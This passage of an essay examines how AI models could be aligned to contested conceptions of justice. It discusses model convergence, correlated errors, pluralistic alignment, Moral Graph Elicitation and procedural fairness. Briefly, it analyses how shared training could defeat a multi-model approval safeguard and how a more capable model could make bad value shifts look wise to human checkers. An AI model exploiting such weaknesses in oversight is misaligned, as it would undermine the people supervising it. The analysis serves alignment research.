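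Davidad therefore needs a reason to think that only one conception of justice would remain coherent after a model had corrected all its other concepts. He compares the concept of good to that of an integral, and would expect aliens to have much the same methods for integrals as we do. Alfour replied that if good were like an integral, morality would have an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems. Davidad pointed out that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined integrals, and that the rule of law and the rights to life and property may already be solutions to some moral problems. Alfour thinks these have too many qualifications to count as solutions. Williams noticed another weakness in comparing ethics to mathematics, which is that all consistent mathematics can belong to one subject, whereas consistent bodies of ethical thought can contradict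 one another.

Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. Alfour would be impressed if solutions to questions such as abortion and euthanasia became common knowledge, provided this wasn't a mass delusion caused by language models. Like Williams, he is asking for agreement that has the right kind of cause.

### Whether understanding "right" is enough

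Davidad's hope resembles an older proposal, described in Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity*, that we could tell a capable AI system to do the right thing and rely on its understanding of the word "right" to determine what it should do.

The entry lists several reasons for doubt. Learners favour categories with simple boundaries, and the boundary of "right" is complicated because it depends on many human values. If 18 things matter and only 17 of them vary in the examples, the learner may miss the last one. A system that looks for the most "right" action will also tend to find extreme cases unlike any it learned from. And people often have to do some philosophy before they can apply "right" to a new situation, which they don't have to do for "blue".

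A commenter on the entry finds these arguments weak. If the boundary is complicated, the system may just need more data. It also doesn't have to treat rightness as a score to maximize. It could hold an incomplete set of tentative views about what is right, along with firm ones about respecting people's autonomy.

Language models have since provided evidence for the commenter's view on clear cases, because they have learned a complicated moral vocabulary from text. But understanding the word doesn't settle disputed cases such as the flute. The problem of the missing eighteenth factor also arises when labels cover only the cases on which all conceptions agree.

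### When models agree for other reasons

Suppose that capable models from ten developers all gave the flute to Carla. Their agreement would be strong evidence that she has the better claim if they had reached their answers independently. Suppose that Carla and Bob are the only candidates, that one of them has the better claim, and that each model has a 60 per cent chance of identifying the right one. If the models' errors are independent and both children start out equally likely, ten answers for Carla make the odds $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, in her favour. If all ten models took their answer from one source that is right 60 per cent of the time, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

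Different language models learn from much of the same text, and developers give them similar post-training to make them helpful and harmless. Models can also learn from one another, because developers sometimes train them on other models' output and the web contains more and more of it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how similar models' answers are on 100 open-ended questions. Individual models often repeated themselves, even with settings chosen to maximize variety. Models of different sizes and families also gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. One prompt asked for a metaphor involving time, which has no correct answer, so similar responses to it must come from something else the models share.

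*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that the similarity is partly an artefact of the comparison. The original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but any two answers to one prompt will have something in common. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20 to 32 per cent still exceeded the original study's threshold for convergence. The original pairs exceeded it roughly two to three times as often, but the re-evaluation leaves open whether the hivemind is real. It also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, so some of the similarity may reflect what models say by default rather than what they can represent.

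A study of moral answers would need the same kind of control. If two models give opposite verdicts on an abortion case, their answers will still contain many of the same considerations, so a general similarity score could make the models appear to agree. Researchers would have to compare the verdicts directly.

Shared sources could also weaken a safeguard that Dale and Saad propose. They would give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks and let it act only when a majority or all of its members agreed. An argument that misled one member would be unlikely to mislead enough others to win approval. In their toy example, the members are three copies of GPT-4, fine-tuned to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. If each member wrongly approved a harmful action one time in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all three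 would approve it one time in a thousand. If their mistakes always coincided, all three would approve it one time in ten.

### Separating the explanations

Researchers could test each of the rival explanations by removing a common source and checking whether models still give the same verdicts on disputed cases:

| Explanation for the agreement | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
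| Shared training text | Train models on separate bodies of text from different traditions | Verdicts follow the text |
| Shared post-training | Compare pretrained models with their chat versions | Agreement appears mainly in the chat versions |
| Learning from other models | Train matched models with and without model-written text | Agreement falls when that text is missing |

There are some hints that training text affects the values a model expresses. A commenter on *Dialogue* reports that early versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave more moralizing answers about drug use when asked in Russian. We would expect this if a model absorbs the dominant view in each language, but not if it consistently applies one concept of good.

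Agreement that survived all three tests would be much better evidence of discovery, but Street's argument would still apply, because humans wrote all the text. To rule out shared evolution, researchers would need learners trained on data from creatures with a different history, like the alien investigators Williams imagined. Simulated societies might serve as a rough substitute, but their designers would have to keep their own values out of the rules.

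McDowell's standard suggests a more practical experiment. Researchers could start several models from opposed conceptions of justice, give them all the same good arguments and see whether their verdicts converge. A second group of models would get flattery, repetition and irrelevant appeals to authority instead. If only the first group converged, that would be some evidence that reasons explain the convergence. The models might still have learned from the same text which arguments people find convincing, so the experiment would work best with models trained on separate texts. Researchers would also have to decide which arguments are good, which McDowell thinks we can do only from within ethics. Someone who believes justice means distributing by need might therefore disagree with someone who believes it means distributing by contribution about how to set up the experiment.

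## Deciding whose conception to elicit

Labels for "just" can select one of the conceptions a model represents, but someone has to decide whose labels to use. A developer training a model today can't postpone that decision until it's clear whether views converge. Schuster and Kilov's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) argues, according to MINT's summary, that current training methods give people who reasonably disagree with a model's answer no good reason to accept it, because the methods neither provide enough evidence that the answer is right nor make it politically legitimate.

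Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that this requires the methods to do a job they were not designed for. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles, both put norms into an AI system. Either would work whether a committee of philosophers or a national vote chose the norms. Proposals for choosing the norms differ in whether people supply a description of their views, a judgment about which values are wiser, or consent to a principle.

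### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a viewpoint someone specifies. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

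Take the two people who share £40,000 a year, one of whom has to spend £6,000 on a wheelchair and care. Suppose half of the public would leave them with equal amounts after those costs, 40 per cent would give them equal incomes, and 10 per cent would try to make them equally satisfied. An Overton-pluralistic model would explain all three views. A steerable model, told to answer as a believer in equal incomes, would give each person £20,000. A distributional model would recommend each division as often as the public favours it, so it would recommend equal incomes 40 per cent of the time.

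The distributional model would be useful for simulating a survey, but it would be a strange way to divide money. If 100 such pairs consulted it, about 50 of the wheelchair users would get £23,000 and about 40 would get £20,000, despite identical circumstances. Probably nobody on any side would call that just. Sorensen and colleagues agree that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

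Post-training seems to make models less distributionally pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans, using a distance that is zero when two sets of answers have the same proportions. For Gemma 7B, the distance was 0.36 before post-training and 0.52 after. The distance between Japanese and American respondents was only 0.26. These are older models, but the distance increased in nearly all the comparisons.

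An Overton-pluralistic model needs a standard for what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They count it as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree. Answers about values can't be verified, so they are judged by how many people would agree with them. By this definition, a defence of slavery would be a correct answer in a society that overwhelmingly accepted slavery. Developers can add their own restrictions, but then what counts as reasonable depends on the developers' values.

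With steering, the difficulty is telling whether the model has really adopted a viewpoint. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on the decision policies of different organizations. In one domain, models whose outputs were about equally accurate differed greatly in how well they followed the organization's process. A model can therefore reach the same verdicts as an organization while applying different values.

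The main objection to all three kinds of pluralism is that a spread of opinion is a fact about people. If support for equal incomes rose from 40 to 60 per cent next year, the wheelchair user would still be owed the same. Sorensen and colleagues can reply that they never meant to settle whom a model should align with. Someone who asks for advice may be best served by hearing every serious view and deciding for themselves. This reply works for advice, but a system that pays out benefits has to choose one amount. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for developers to state whose judgments define success, which makes the choice visible, but developers still have to decide whose judgments to use.

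### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to get more from people than their opinions. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, collects what people care about in a situation and asks which of those values are wiser. It has five steps:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
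2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks the participant what an assistant should consider when answering. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a real choice they made and what they paid attention to.
3. The chatbot turns the answers into a *values card*, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. It leaves out considerations that are merely instrumental. For someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, whether it is open is instrumental, but whether it allows an intimate conversation is not. The participant can edit the card.
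4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one card's value to another's. Participants say whether the person in each story became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, an arrow in the *moral graph* connects the first card to the second for that context. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, then ranks the cards. A card gains more from an arrow that starts at a highly ranked card than from one that starts at an obscure card.

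Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first might clarify what mattered about the second, or balance it with something else that matters.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. The other questions came from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework and from someone asking what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt that the process represented them well. Each also saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their card's position was fair. This second question covered only the part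 of the graph around their own card.

The method may also identify expertise without anyone naming experts in advance. In the interviews about abortion, 60 participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Their most common card, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is only one card on one topic, and only about 13 of the 60 participants produced it.

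Participants endorsed 38.2 per cent of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3 per cent of those from other scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalize to new situations, but we would expect the same result if the cards were too general to be informative about any particular situation.

A critic can object that the graph records what a majority thought after reading a story designed to make one value look wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's own bias could affect the stories. To check this, researchers could also write a story for the opposite move. If participants approved of both, the arrow would reflect the writing rather than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that a vote on whether one value improves on another, with the reasons in view, contains more information than a vote for a favourite. They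 also hope that a superintelligent system could add new values and arrows for people to check, which would be a very direct form of weak supervision of values. But a more capable writer could also make a bad move seem wise, so people's checks would become less reliable when they were most needed.

The method is least useful when one person's gain is another's loss. People who favour need and people who favour contribution might both accept a card about noticing what each child would lose without the flute, but only one child can have it. Klingefjord and colleagues left out conflicts for which they could find no balancing value, about 4 per cent of cases. For questions about who wins and loses, they suggest separate models for different people, or a vote. None of their three scenarios asked participants to divide anything, so the high approval ratings are weak evidence that the method works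 for distributive justice.

### Thick models of value

In December 2025, several of the same researchers proposed a broader programme in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They argue that developers represent values too thinly. A ranking of preferences shows that someone puts career before relationships, but not whether this comes from ambition or social pressure. Plain text can leave the intended behaviour unspecified. A model told to "be helpful" might answer a student's take-home exam questions, refuse, or explain the concepts without giving the answers.

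A *thick model of value* would record a value together with its structure and reasons. The name comes from thick concepts, though what is thick here is the representation. A thin value such as justice could have a thick representation that stated what it requires in a given setting and why. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure:

- restrict what counts as a value, for example to considerations that people see as part of living well;
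- require a link to real practice, so that a norm has to be one that a community actually accepts;
- test whether a value does what values are for, such as helping people with different interests live together;
- accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an omission.

This could help distinguish a supervisor's slip from an exception they believe in, which choices alone can't do. Suppose a supervisor who believes in need awards the flute to Carla. If their recorded reasoning is that need matters because nobody should go without the means to a decent life, and that a flute isn't one of those means, the label is probably not a slip. But people do invent reasons after the fact, so the record wouldn't be conclusive.

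Edelman and colleagues describe the thick-values approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Moral Graph Elicitation is their main worked example, and it stops before training a model. They also cite artificial agents that learn norms by watching how a group behaves, and formal models of reasoning about what others would agree to. These are useful components, but they don't show that a language model trained on thick values judges disputed cases better than one trained on preferences or text.

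A sceptic may doubt that the structure is neutral. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits how people can say things but not what they can say. But in the abortion interviews, some people began with a reply such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended with a card about consulting trusted mentors. For someone who thinks that what matters is obeying scripture, that card is about something else. The best evidence for neutrality is that participants whose first answers were highly ideological felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did. Even so, a definition of "value" that turns commands into things to attend to will suit some moral outlooks better than others.

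### Principles that people could accept as fair

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, thinks the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair while keeping their different values, rather than to find the true moral theory. Even someone who had found that theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles, and the wheelchair case shows how much each would settle.

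One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which some people base on the sanctity of life and others on welfare. But both of the popular ways of dividing the £40,000 let the wheelchair user pay for her care, so people who agree on a right to health care could still disagree about which division to use. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but substantial disagreement about what they mean. Razeghi (2026) similarly argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that someone still has to interpret an agreed principle in each case.

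Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position or moral beliefs. Someone who didn't know whether they would need the wheelchair would face £14,000 or £20,000 after costs under equal incomes, and £17,000 either way under the other split. If both positions are equally likely, equal incomes also average £17,000. A cautious person would choose the guaranteed £17,000, but someone indifferent to risk would have no reason to prefer either split. So we can't use the veil to choose between them until we decide how cautious the people behind it should be.

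The last option is to combine people's views, by adding up their preferences or through voting and public discussion. A vote would produce an answer, and people who took part might accept it even if they lost. But someone has to decide who votes and how to count the votes, and Gabriel sees "the prospect of regress" here.

### The regress

People who disagree about fairness will also disagree about which procedure is fair. Sorensen and colleagues provide an example without intending to. They discuss combining the ratings $j_1,\dots,j_n$ that members of a jury give to an answer with

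$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i j_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

When $\alpha = 0$, this is the average rating, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the lowest rating. Suppose three jurors rate one policy 9, 9 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first policy has the higher average (6.3 against 5), but the second has the higher lowest rating (5 against 1). Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means choosing between maximizing the total and protecting the worst-off, and the jury was supposed to help resolve that dispute about justice. If the jury votes on $\alpha$, it also needs a rule for counting those votes.

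Other procedures have the same problem. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. To apply this to the flute, we would have to know whether Bob's poverty gives him a stronger claim than Carla's work gives her. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, conclude that combining people's views only moves the moral weighing elsewhere, often to where it is hard to see.

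One reply is that a regress ends wherever people agree. The children's parents might all accept a coin toss or a teacher's decision, each for their own reasons, even if they disagree about who deserves the flute. Carla's parents could refuse a coin toss because its result wouldn't depend on the work she did. But procedures often have wider support than any of the outcomes they might produce, which is why people who lose elections usually accept the result.

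Another reply is that justification doesn't need a foundation. *Justice After Identity* recommends Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together. No principle or procedure has to come first, so the method avoids the regress. But people who start from different judgments may reach different equilibria.

Steingrüber and Baum offer a third reply. If we knew what justice required, we could justify a norm by showing that it was correct. Because we don't, democratic approaches try to justify norms politically, by giving everyone affected a say. This kind of justification doesn't assume that there is a right answer, or that voters are more likely than not to find it. Condorcet's jury theorem, which supports the claim that crowds are wise, assumes both. It shows that if 101 voters each have an independent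 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum still doubt that political justification is enough by itself, and suggest combining public participation with expert judgment and safeguards against monopolies in AI.

The regress is therefore a good objection to any claim that a procedure is neutral, but it is weaker against Gabriel, who asks only for principles that people widely consider fair.

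### What weak supervision could supply

Each proposal contains questions with checkable answers, alongside choices that no check can make:

| Proposal | Questions with checkable answers | Choices that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Present all reasonable answers | Which answers do people give, and does the reply include them? | How much support makes an answer reasonable? |
| Adopt a named viewpoint | What does the viewpoint imply in this case? | Which viewpoints may users request? |
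| Match a population | What share of people give each answer? | Which population? |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Do people endorse this card or this comparison? | Who takes part, and what happens when values conflict? |
| Thick models of value | What reasons do people give, and does a verdict fit them? | What counts as a value? |
| Fair principles | Which principles do people accept, and what would follow from each? | Which procedure, and whose acceptance counts? |

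Weak supervision is a reasonable method for the middle column. Suppose a supervisor labels which divisions leave people with equal amounts after costs, but sometimes forgets to subtract the cost of care. A student that represents the correct calculation could do better than the supervisor, and everyone would agree that it had. The performance gap recovered would have a single meaning, as it does for sums.

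For questions about what people think, the human simulator is not a problem, because the developer wants a model that reports what people would say. Mahbub and colleagues' results for countries and parties suggest that this knowledge is often available without human labels. It is less clear that a model could predict what people would accept after hearing good arguments, since surveys mostly record what they think now. A student trained on those surveys would probably learn present opinion, including any prejudices that people would give up on reflection.

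Prediction also can't replace the consent that a political justification requires. A model might forecast a referendum on disability benefits perfectly, but if the government cancelled the vote and enacted the predicted result, the people affected would have had no say.
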